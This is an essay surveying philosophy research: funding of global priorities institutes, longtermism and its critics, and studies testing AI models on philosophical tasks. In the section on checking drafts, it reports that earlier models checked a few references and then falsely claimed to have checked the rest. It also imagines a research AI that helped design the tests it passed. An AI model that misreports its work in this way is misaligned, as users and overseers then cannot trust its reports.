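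People also disagree about the health of the profession that remains. The chancellors of Vanderbilt University and Washington University asked Boghossian and nine other scholars to investigate whether politics had distorted research in the humanities. Two of them, Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen, wrote a separate report on philosophy, which appeared in October 2026. According to *The Vanderbilt Report's Sub-Report on Philosophy* (Weinberg 2026), they found philosophy "generally healthy" in this respect, with the philosophy of sex and gender as the main exception. They say that people in that field who question certain widely held views, such as that trans women are women, have been excluded from conferences, and that journals have been pressured not to publish them.

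Weinberg thinks Fine and Rosen overlook the effect of social media, where philosophers on both sides argue as activists as well as scholars. He suggests that people who have been insulted in public may reasonably doubt that an opponent will debate in good faith. 3:16 AM's *My Initial Response to the 'Report on the State of Scholarship'* criticizes how the main report generalizes about whole disciplines. Boghossian and colleagues themselves call their conclusions provisional and say their examples do not show how common the problems are.

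More broadly, Fine told The Vanderbilt Hustler that he had seen "a steady erosion of scholarly standards" in almost sixty years as an academic (*Vanderbilt and WashU commissioned report on politicization of humanities fields sparks controversy*, 2026). This is one person's impression, and it covers a period in which philosophers produced much of the work that optimists cite. A field can also be free of political pressure and still make little progress. But if Fine and Rosen are right about research on sex and gender, hiring more people to do it would achieve less than it should, because newcomers would have good reason to avoid the views that most need testing.

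## Global priorities research as a test of directed funding

Global priorities research is academic work, mainly in philosophy and economics, on how to do the most good with limited resources. A few wealthy people have paid for much of it, hoping the answers would guide charities and governments. It is a better test of directed funding than most large gifts to philosophy because donors helped create the field. Most such gifts have supported topics that philosophers already studied, such as free will.

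### The institutes and their funders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. In Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, he describes it as a place "where one could focus full-time on these big-picture questions". The technology writer James Martin funded its first three years. Sandberg (2024) writes in his insider's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that FHI at first had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and that they took on some less relevant projects to pay the bills.

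Donations rose sharply after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI. The largest came from Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributed the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

| Group | Years | Largest known source of money | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005–2024 | £14.9 million from Open Philanthropy | about 40 staff at its peak |
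| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | 2018–2025 | $17.6 million from Open Philanthropy | 15 full-time researchers in 2021 |
| Global Priorities Research Group, London School of Economics (LSE) | from 2026 | $5.3 million from Good Ventures | two leaders, now hiring two postdocs |

Extra money did not keep FHI growing. Much of a £13.3 million grant from 2018 went unspent because, Sandberg says, the philosophy faculty had too little administrative capacity to make the appointments. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds. One small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Sandberg also admits that FHI neglected its relations with the faculty. FHI closed in April 2024.

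The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened at Oxford in early 2018. The University of Oxford's *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* names Luke Ding, Shamil Chandaria and Open Philanthropy as the founding donors. Private donors had given £3 million by late 2019. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to GPI, the last from October 2023. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, and its published history gives no reason.

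Two of GPI's philosophers, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, now lead the LSE group, which started in October 2026. Weinberg (2026) reports in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* that it will focus on the challenges of advanced AI. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, funds the group. At about the same time, the University of Toronto announced a project on artificial consciousness, with a grant from Longview Philanthropy. Its core team includes Christian Tarsney, who also used to work at GPI.

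### How the direction worked

Open Philanthropy gave its money to GPI as general support, so the institute's staff decided what to study. The donors influenced the research mainly by choosing whom to fund. The staff coordinated their work through a published agenda. For the first version, *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2017), Greaves and MacAskill looked for topics that were especially important, tractable or neglected. The next version, *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019), gave first place to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. GPI reports that all its researchers worked on longtermism in the 2018–19 academic year, often writing papers together.

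The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) offered full-time research posts without an ordinary lecturer's teaching load. It also tried to interest people elsewhere in its research. GPI reports that in 2020–21, 118 philosophers and 61 economists from outside attended its workshops, and 26 early-career researchers joined a four-week program that ended in a conference. It awarded a doctoral scholarship in each subject and ran an essay prize for master's students. The new group at LSE leaves its postdocs more freedom. *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)* asks them to spend at least half their time on the group's agenda, which they will help to set.

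This produced a good deal of respected work, including ten papers that GPI's staff wrote or co-wrote in four of the most selective philosophy journals (*Ethics*, *Noûs*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*). But publications are a poor measure of progress, so this section also looks at what happened to three of the field's central problems.

### The case for strong longtermism

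In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill argue that in a wide range of decisions, the best option is one of the few with the best expected effects on the very long-run future. An expected effect is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. They reason that the future could contain vastly more lives than the present, that a life matters equally whenever it occurs, and that actions we take now can predictably improve the far future.

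Many people would question the last step, because the effects of most actions seem to fade or become unpredictable. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some conditions tend to persist once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, and a permanent dictatorship might be another.

Suppose a donor has $1 million. If bed nets against malaria save one life for every $5,000, the money would save 200 lives. Suppose the money could instead reduce the chance of human extinction this century by one in a billion. Suppose also that if humanity survives the century, it will last 10,000 centuries on average, with 10 billion people born in each. That is 100 trillion lives, and one billionth of that is 100,000, or 500 times as many as the nets would save. The nets would be the better choice only if the money reduced the risk by less than two in a trillion.

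The case for the future is even stronger on Greaves and MacAskill's own figures. In a 2021 version of the paper, they suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. On their smallest estimate of the number of future lives, also 100 trillion, every $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives.

One might accept all this and still deny that we ought to act on it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that when the stakes are this high, we ought to do roughly what has the best results. Mogensen rejects that principle in *Staking Our Future*, a GPI working paper from 2019. The stakes largely concern whether people who would otherwise never exist get to live, and he doubts that this can override our other duties in the way a huge benefit to existing people might.

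### Thorstad's criticism

David Thorstad, who joined GPI as a postdoc in 2020, thinks that longtermists greatly overestimate the value of reducing extinction risk. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he examines a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and extinction has the same probability, *r*, in every century. If humanity survives the present century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is

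*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … = *v*/*r*

Many longtermists think the risk is high. At 20 percent a century, with 10 billion lives per century, *v*/*r* is only 50 billion lives. The donor's million dollars would then save 50 lives on average by reducing the risk, a quarter as many as the nets. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only *r* × *v*/*r*, or *v*, the value of one century. In this model, a higher risk does not make reducing it by a given proportion more valuable, because it also shortens the expected future.

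Longtermists usually reply that we live in an unusually dangerous time. If the risk falls to one in 10,000 after this century, the expected future is again 10,000 centuries long and the donor's money again saves 100,000 lives. Thorstad answers that the reasons given for expecting such a fall are weak. Settling other planets, for instance, would protect humanity from an asteroid but perhaps not from a hostile AI system. Longtermists can respond that they don't need to be confident, because even with a 1 percent chance that the risk will fall that far, the money still saves about 1,000 lives on average, five times as many as the nets.

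In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad adds that some calculations confuse the risk in one century with the risk over the whole future. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 10,000 centuries, the risk must average no more than about 0.14 percent a century, far below what many longtermists believe it is today.

He has also questioned how widely the conclusion applies. According to the abstract that the Global Priorities Institute published, he argues in *The Scope of Longtermism* that few decisions include an option whose long-run benefits far outweigh everything else, and that people may be unaware of such an option even where one exists. He accepts that the argument works in some cases, such as early efforts to track large asteroids.

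Philosophers have not settled whether strong longtermism is true, but the debate has established that someone who thinks extinction risk is high cannot infer from this alone that reducing it is enormously valuable. They also need a reason to think the risk will later fall.

### Cluelessness

The donor's calculation includes the lives that nets save now but leaves out what happens afterwards. James Lenman argued in 2000 that we know almost nothing about most of the consequences of our actions. Helping someone across a road, for example, delays a few drivers, which may change when they conceive children. Different people would then exist for the rest of history, and one of them might be a tyrant.

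Greaves replied in 2016 that this kind of ignorance is harmless. We have no more reason to think that helping will produce a tyrant than prevent one, so the two possibilities cancel out. She was more worried about cases where we have reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. Saving children from malaria may make the population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population might produce more inventions, or do more damage to the climate.

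In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Mogensen explores what follows if the evidence in such cases does not support any single set of probabilities. Suppose that in the short run, nets do 200 lives' worth more good than a charity that grants wishes to sick children. The long-run effects favor the nets by a further 10,000 lives on one reasonable set of probabilities, and favor the wishes by 10,000 on another. A common rule for such cases permits any option unless an alternative is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. Since the nets are 10,200 lives better on one set and 9,800 worse on the other, the rule permits giving to either charity. Mogensen concludes that on these assumptions, someone who cares equally about everyone, whenever they live, cannot say it is better to give to the nets.

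A longtermist might take this as a reason to work on preventing extinction instead, since the long-run effects of doing so seem clearer. But the 2019 agenda includes the question of whether humanity's continued existence is good or bad overall. Anyone unsure whether the future will contain more happiness than suffering may also be clueless about whether preventing extinction is good.

Each proposed solution has a drawback. Insisting on a single best guess for every probability may produce numbers that are little better than invented. Giving less weight to remote consequences abandons the impartiality that the field starts from. Mogensen and Thorstad have examined a rule used in policy analysis, which favors options that do well enough in a wide range of scenarios. They ask whether the rule implicitly relies on probabilities, and why anyone should settle for "well enough". This work has set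 out the options without establishing which is right, and it has made decisions harder for donors who thought they could be sure about bed nets.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous benefits

The longtermist case also depends on taking very small probabilities seriously. In this literature, fanaticism is the view that any certain benefit, however large, is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough one, however small the chance. People who maximize expected value are committed to this view. For example, they must prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 2,000 trillion lives to saving 1,000 lives for certain.

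Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain why this is hard to avoid in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). In a simple version of their argument, you can save 10 lives for certain. Someone offers you a 99 percent chance of saving 100 lives instead, which looks clearly better. Then they offer a 98 percent chance of saving 1,000, and so on, each time multiplying the number of lives by ten and cutting the chance of success by a hundredth of its current value. After 2,000 swaps, your chance of saving anyone is less than one in 500 million.

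If you accept every swap as an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, you must prefer this minute chance to saving 10 lives for certain. You can avoid that conclusion by refusing a swap, but then you have to turn down a benefit ten times as large, or even one a million times as large, to avoid a very slight drop in the chance of success. Alternatively, you can deny transitivity, as some people do in population ethics.

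Hayden Wilkinson, another GPI philosopher, accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues, for example, that people who reject it may have to let their choices depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which they cannot affect. Jeffrey Sanford Russell objected to this argument, and Wilkinson replied in 2024.

Small risks add up, which is a problem for people who would ignore any probability below a threshold, such as one in a million. If two million people each ignore a one-in-two-million chance of killing someone, they will kill one person on average.

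Tarsney proposes a compromise in *Expected Value, to a Point* (2025). He starts from a weak principle that is very hard to reject. Under this principle, you should choose one option over another if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. The principle doesn't settle most risky choices when we consider them alone. But we are also very uncertain about how much value the world contains regardless of what we do. Tarsney shows that once we include this uncertainty, the principle often requires us to maximize expected value when the probabilities are moderate, but leaves us free to ignore some extremely small ones.

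Beckstead and Thomas's paradox is the clearest result of the three debates. Like the theorems of population ethics, it rules out some options but leaves open which of the rest is right. It also shows how much the longtermist's last reply to Thorstad depends on the unsettled question of how to weigh small probabilities, since that reply multiplies one small probability by another.

### Donors and a narrow circle

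If the same few people pay for research, carry it out and judge it, they may overlook mistakes that outsiders would notice. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* lists Beckstead as the investigator for its first grant to GPI, and he later wrote the paper on tiny probabilities with Thomas, who worked at GPI. GPI shared a building with FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and recruited partly from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In its 2020–21 report, GPI acknowledged that its staff, like the movement and GPI's academic fields, were mostly white men, and that this could discourage others from joining.

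The choice of questions also favors certain moral views. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary (2021) objects that the movement's detached, quantitative thinking distorts moral judgment and distracts from unjust institutions. Philosophers who agree with her are unlikely to apply for a post at LSE, where the agenda emphasizes impartial concern for well-being.

However, Thorstad and Mogensen wrote several of the strongest objections to longtermism while they worked at GPI, and Open Philanthropy kept renewing its support for the institute. Other funding also distorts research. FHI's first major project was a study of human enhancement for the European Union, and its researchers had to produce what the grant required while trying to protect time for the questions they cared about. Still, most of GPI's internal critics shared its interest in impartial value and expected benefits, so their work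 is better evidence that the institute tolerated dissent about its conclusions than that it tested its starting point.

### Effects on how people spend money

The Global Priorities Institute's purpose was to inform decisions, but its staff had no good way of telling whether it did. In 2021 the institute said that it relied on crude indicators such as the number of papers, without measuring their quality, citations or influence on philanthropy. A project to design better indicators stopped when the research manager resigned. The institute also worried that its work might become too "ivory-tower" to help people who decide where money goes.

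The research may not have changed its main donor's priorities. Open Philanthropy was already funding FHI in 2017, before GPI opened, as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI. Longtermist arguments may have given donors a better justification for what they were doing, or made them more confident in it, without changing where the money went.

Governments may not need those arguments either. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the interests of people alive today, already justifies spending much more on preventing disasters. If they are right, governments can do much of what longtermists recommend while philosophers still disagree about the far future.

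FHI's effects are more visible. Sandberg reports that a British prime minister quoted *The Precipice*, a book by FHI's Toby Ord about threats to humanity's survival, in a speech at the United Nations. FHI's AI governance team became an independent organization in 2021, and an FHI administrator became the first executive director of a similar institute at Cambridge. Sandberg says his history is not unbiased. Much of this influence also came from books, policy advice and new organizations, so it is weak evidence that paying for technical philosophy changes decisions.

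### What would have happened anyway

Several of the field's main ideas are older than GPI. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the size of the future makes even a tiny reduction in extinction risk extremely valuable. Beckstead defended a form of longtermism in his 2013 dissertation, and Lenman's and Greaves's papers on cluelessness appeared before 2018. Greaves and MacAskill already worked at Oxford and would probably have continued to study these questions without GPI, though with less time and fewer colleagues. But the detailed work on fanaticism would probably have appeared more slowly if GPI had not hired several people interested in it.

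The same difficulty arises in judging the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) by the careers of the people it trained. GPI lists 14 places that former members of its predoctoral program in economics took up at universities including Stanford, Chicago and MIT. That record is impressive, but a selective program recruits people who would do well elsewhere. The philosophers GPI hired would have written about something else without it, and nobody can say whether that work would have been more or less valuable.

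GPI's record is strong evidence that money can change what philosophers work on. Within seven years, a few donors turned a handful of neglected questions into a field with its own agenda, critics and results. This may have been easier because few people had worked on these questions and many of the questions suited formal methods. The same money might achieve much less on an old problem such as free will.

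Research in the field has also continued since both Oxford institutes closed. PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists eight speakers for the LSE group's first workshop, on 16 and 17 December 2026. They come from eight universities and include Greaves and Tarsney, both formerly of GPI. The group hopes its postdocs will start in September 2027. If it surveyed specialists before then and again when the posts end four years later, it could at least measure whether their opinions had changed, which GPI never did.

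## Tests of AI systems on philosophical work

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, might judge philosophical arguments well without being able to summarize a debate, write a paper that a journal would accept, or find something new. Researchers have tested the first of these abilities more carefully than the others. Most published scores are for models released between 2023 and 2025, which companies have since replaced with stronger ones.

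### Judging arguments

Testing a model on mathematics or programming is fairly easy because people can check its answers, but nobody can check whether utilitarianism is true. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025; online July 2026) calls such questions conceptual. These questions have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, but people can still make progress on them by considering arguments.

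Cooper and colleagues test whether models can judge arguments rather than conclusions, because they think people can agree about arguments more easily, especially when the context is clear. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism only for cases where the amount of well-being is finite, and Bob objects that the theory fails when the amount is infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that Bob's objection does not address Alice's claim.

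The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 short texts, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, the mind and AI safety. Models wrote about half of the critiques. People rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several criteria, including centrality (how much the issue it attacks matters to the text), strength (how well the attack succeeds), correctness, clarity and overall quality.

One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers since David Hume have thought impossible:

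1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, since the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and someone who rejects all morality could accept it. Three people gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. A better critique is that the second premise supports the conclusion only if it implies the moral claim that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same people rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

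Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave the bad critique 0.9. In its explanation, it correctly noted that the first premise describes a belief, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest errors. They think models typically fail this way, by reaching a verdict without much thought. When they included worked examples in the instructions, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these errors.

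Cooper and colleagues score a model by comparing its ranking of two critiques of the same text with a person's ranking. If the rankings agree, the model's loss is 0. If the model reverses them, its loss is the difference between the person's two ratings, and if the model ties them, its loss is half that difference. Emery Cooper rated the two Aunt Dahlia critiques 0 and 1, so a model that preferred the bad one would have a loss of 1. Reversing two critiques that she had rated 0.43 and 0.45 would give a loss of 0.02. The table gives the average loss for some of the models.

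| Model | Average ranking loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 0.148 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Random ratings would reverse about half the pairs. GPT-5's loss corresponds to reversing a little under a quarter of them, if its errors were as serious as random ones. The figures are uncertain by about 0.02 either way, so the order of the top few models could be due to chance. But newer and larger models generally did better, as they do on other tests.

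Extra reasoning time made little difference. Many models can work through a problem at length before they answer, which has greatly improved their results in mathematics and programming. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of similar models with and without this feature. It reduced the loss in six pairs, increased it in three and left one unchanged, and the differences were mostly small. The loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 and rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4.

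Their best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If so, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to progress in philosophy. However, the comparison leaves out the two best models, GPT-5 and o3-pro, because neither had a matching version that didn't reason before answering.

### How far the human judges agreed

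The quality of the ratings a model is compared with limits how well it can score. Cooper and colleagues compared people with one another using a second measure, which combines the differences between two sets of ratings on all the qualities. On 209 critiques that Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had both rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other people also agreed with Cooper more closely than GPT-5 did.

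Four people also rated the same 52 critiques separately, and two others rated some of them. The group then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. Afterwards each person's ratings were within about 0.07 of the group's average, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. Only three large disagreements remained, one of them over how convincing an intuition was. In one case the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. This supports the idea that people can judge arguments more objectively than conclusions.

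The test still mostly measures agreement with one person, since Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques and the others rated far fewer. The people who discussed their ratings were her coauthors and two colleagues, and philosophers with other backgrounds might not agree so easily. Even the Aunt Dahlia ratings rest on a view that a defender of the argument could reject, by insisting that the second premise is factual because it only says that certain beliefs are true.

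Models may also be able to score well without understanding the arguments. Most of the critiques that models wrote are weak, while nearly all the long ones that the researchers wrote are strong, so a model that only recognized the researchers' style would do fairly well.

### Moral competence

Philosophers also have to notice which facts matter before they can argue about them. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. In their first experiment, the models and a group of laypeople answered questions about 12 moral stories from earlier research. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs, choosing the one that better identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a clear conclusion, or recognized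 what further information would help.

None of the models did significantly worse than the laypeople on any of these tasks, and each did significantly better on at least one. The largest advantage, in identifying relevant features, was modest. The statistical model that Kilov and colleagues fitted implies that people would prefer GPT-4o's answer on that task to a layperson's about 58 percent of the time.

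Published moral stories usually leave out irrelevant details, which makes the relevant ones easier to identify. For a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 new stories from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language, and left the relevant features among irrelevant ones. Three models were now significantly worse than laypeople at identifying the relevant features, while the other three did not differ significantly from laypeople. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an expected preference rate of about 41 percent.

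Kilov and colleagues conclude that earlier tests probably overestimate models' moral reasoning. This is reasonable to suspect, but the two experiments also used different human answers, and if those in the second were better, every model would have looked worse. Both experiments favored the humans, because the researchers compared the best human answer to each story with each model's first answer.

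The second experiment also included answers from professional moral philosophers, which were not significantly better than the laypeople's on any task. This fits other evidence that philosophers have little advantage in judging cases. But the 586 judges were also laypeople, and may not have recognized answers that a philosopher would consider better.

Scientific American describes an experiment in which 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's moral advice as more thoughtful and correct than advice by Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in a column called The Ethicist. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned that such ratings may be a poor measure, since these dilemmas seldom have a clear right answer. The experiment shows that people liked the advice, which is useful to know about a system that millions consult, but they might also like bad advice if it were well written.

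### Answers that philosophers judged blind

Meng, Ye and colleagues followed 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025 for *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025). More than half were students at the start, and a few participants dropped out. Each year the participants wrote questions they thought would best distinguish human answers from AI ones. Eleven philosophy professors each answered one question, and a current model answered all of them. The participants then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

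| Year | Model | Average score, AI | Average score, professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 GPT-4.5 scored higher than the professors on all six qualities in the rating scheme, even though the participants had chosen questions to expose the difference between people and machines. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 against 3.6). Experts had previously been able to tell text by the older GPT-3 from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's more often than chance, though less reliably than expected, according to *From Text to Discovery* (2026).

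With only eleven professors giving one answer each, a few careless replies could lower the human average a good deal. Professors also have less reason to take care when answering a researcher's question than when writing for publication. The same eleven professors' average rose by almost half a point over the three years, so the questions may have become easier or the judges more generous. Either change could explain some of the AI's improvement, but not why it overtook the professors.

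In interviews, the same participants became more doubtful that AI could do philosophy at all. Most resisted it at first, then accepted it as a useful assistant, and by 2025 were arguing that philosophy needs experience of life and a commitment to values that a machine can't have. One also complained that when he attacked a model's argument about free will, it repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. The blind ratings could not test how well a model revises its view when challenged, because the researchers started a new session after every question.

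In a later version of the study, the researchers call the gap between the interviews and the scores "a failure of expectation calibration". Weinberg (2026) discusses this version in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* and suggests that some participants may simply have changed their standards after the AI met them. But a person can consistently admire a text and deny that the system behind it understands anything. It is harder to reconcile the scores with the view of those who said that only people could be original, since as a group they rated the AI's answers as slightly more original than the professors'.

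### Summarizing debates

There is less evidence about summaries, although summarizing may be the easiest way for philosophers to use AI. A summary should report what each side argues and how opinion divides. Models are known to be weak at the second task, since Shi and Haupt's simulated philosophers agreed with one another too much. David Freeborn also had several models answer the 2020 PhilPapers Survey for themselves. Most of them often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers, according to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views Do AIs Take*. A model's own opinion therefore doesn't show where a debate stands.

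Because general chatbots may cite odd or invented sources, some philosophers have built specialized tools. Daily Nous' *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (2026) presented one in February and invited readers to try it. In October, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test with separate tasks for understanding theories of law and applying them in legal reasoning. The separation is useful because a system could describe a theory correctly and still misapply it.

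The newest models appear to be much better at checking whether a draft represents its sources fairly. In *Skill Issue*, Skorburg (2026) describes using models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on his own essays. He says that earlier models would check a few references carefully and then falsely report having checked the rest, while these keep checking. In one case, he had written that activating a "pain" pattern inside a model made it more likely to press a button for relief. The AI found that a revised version of the study had added controls that undermined this reading.

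This is one philosopher's experience, and he doesn't say how many of the AI's corrections were wrong. Skorburg also reports a better measurement from mathematics. When the mathematician Daniel Litt had an AI reviewer check twenty of his own published papers, 272 of its 278 comments identified genuine problems. Philosophers could run the same test on their own papers' claims about sources, which they can usually check. Counting the genuine problems among the AI's objections to their arguments would be harder.

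### Writing passable papers

Philosophy journals already publish text that AI has written or edited. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, ran a detection program on philosophy papers from 2021 onwards in two respected journals and two large online archives. He set the program to flag about 1 percent of the papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which were written before ChatGPT existed. With this setting, he estimates that about 12 percent of the philosophy published in 2026 involved AI.

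If the program still wrongly flags human writing at the same low rate, most of that 12 percent was flagged correctly. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) points out that another detector or threshold would give a different figure. The figure also counts any text that has passed through an AI system, including text by philosophers who wrote their own arguments and used AI to translate or polish them. It therefore shows that editors and referees accept text written or edited by AI, but doesn't measure how often they accept philosophical arguments that AI produced.

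In August 2026 a philosophy journal published an article that AI had largely written. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg 2026) mentions the article, along with reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. Its publication is weak evidence about how such papers would do in ordinary anonymous review, because the journal knew how the article had been produced and may have been interested for that reason.

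Acceptance by a journal also becomes a worse measure of quality when papers take almost no effort to produce. Suppose referees wrongly accept 2 percent of weak papers. A philosopher who submits two weak papers a year will rarely get one accepted, but someone who submits a thousand AI-generated ones can expect about twenty acceptances. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that readers can't examine every argument, so they take an expert's decision to write something as a sign that it is worth their time, and that AI text lacks this sign even when the words are just as good.

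Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are running a fairer test of what AI can write, the first AI Philosophy Competition, with funding from Forethought. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to do most of the writing, though people could give it some guidance. Each entrant also had to explain how they produced the essays. The judges include Chalmers, Greaves, Tarsney and Cappelen. The three best essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods. The organizers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

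Expert judges are a clear improvement on online volunteers, and a full essay is a harder task than a short answer. But entrants will pick their best attempts and judges will pick the best of those, so the winners will show what AI can do with human help rather than what it usually does. The judges will also know that AI wrote the essays. To compare them with human work, the organizers would need to mix in unpublished essays by philosophers and hide who wrote which. The entrants' explanations may be more informative than the ranking, particularly if they show how much the people contributed. Weinberg lists the competition and a study of AI's philosophical skills, which Daily Nous covered on 25 September 2026, as efforts to measure whether AI can produce philosophical research.

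### Finding something new

None of these tests shows that AI can make philosophical discoveries. The originality scores in the 16-scholar study come closest, but they record readers' impressions of short answers. An idea can seem original only because the reader hasn't seen it before, and a new idea can still be wrong.

In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, wrote in October that there were no well-documented cases of AI solving a philosophical problem, though he is optimistic about the technology. He contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where AI has disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry and found a new way to multiply certain matrices. He also finds that models tend to dwell on minor technical points, and notes that nobody has specialized them for philosophical innovation.

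The only results on record are smaller ones, such as the contradiction that a theorem-proving program found in Gödel's axioms for the existence of God. The discovery was new, but people had already put the argument into symbols.

Success is harder to define for less formal questions. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, asks philosophers to help define it for Pensatura, a system he is developing to answer philosophical questions. One possible test is to train a model only on texts from before a known discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself, for instance by finding a counterexample to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In that case, the texts would have to predate Russell's stopped-clock example as well as Gettier's paper. A model trained on so little text might fail because it lacks general ability, so only a success would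 tell us much.

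## Whether AI could speed up philosophy before its answers are needed

Advanced AI may force people to act on some philosophical questions before philosophers have answered them. According to *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's notes on the last chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks of a discovery as making information available sooner, since someone would probably have made it later anyway. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, an earlier answer is worth little, and later people or machines will be better equipped to find one. Bostrom therefore recommends working now on questions whose answers people need soon, such as how to make AI safe, and leaving the rest for later.

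Suppose philosophers would normally answer a question in 2060, and extra effort now would bring the answer forward to 2050. The effort is very valuable if people have to make an irreversible decision in 2055. It is much less valuable if they have to decide in 2040, or if nothing depends on the answer until 2070. Even if they have to decide in 2040, the effort might not be wasted, because an incomplete answer by then could rule out one of the options.

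### Questions that may not wait

One urgent question is whether AI systems have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Companies already create and run many copies of these systems, and Clay notes that Anthropic has a research program on whether they might deserve moral consideration. Another is how much authority to give them. Clay imagines an AI company deciding how far to trust a research system that helped design the tests it has just passed. The company has to judge how much evidence the test results provide, and then how much risk it may take on other people's behalf.

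The obvious objection is that humanity could defer these questions by avoiding irreversible steps until AI systems are much better thinkers, and then ask them. In support of this, Bentham's Bulldog argues that once AI can do a vast amount of intellectual labor, people can use some of it to design better ways of doing philosophy, including ways nobody has thought of yet.

Deferral works well for some questions, such as how to use distant galaxies, which nobody needs to answer yet. It works less well for the moral status of AI systems, because carrying on as before is also a choice. If the systems can suffer, waiting twenty years means twenty years of suffering. Protecting them in the meantime has drawbacks, and doesn't benefit them if they can't suffer. A company that waits may also lose business to one that doesn't.

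Before people defer to an AI system on a philosophical question, they need a reason to trust its judgment on matters they can't check. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that designing a reliable method might require already being able to answer such questions. So even someone who wants to leave most of philosophy to AI has to work out how to recognize good philosophical judgment, and what to do in the meantime.

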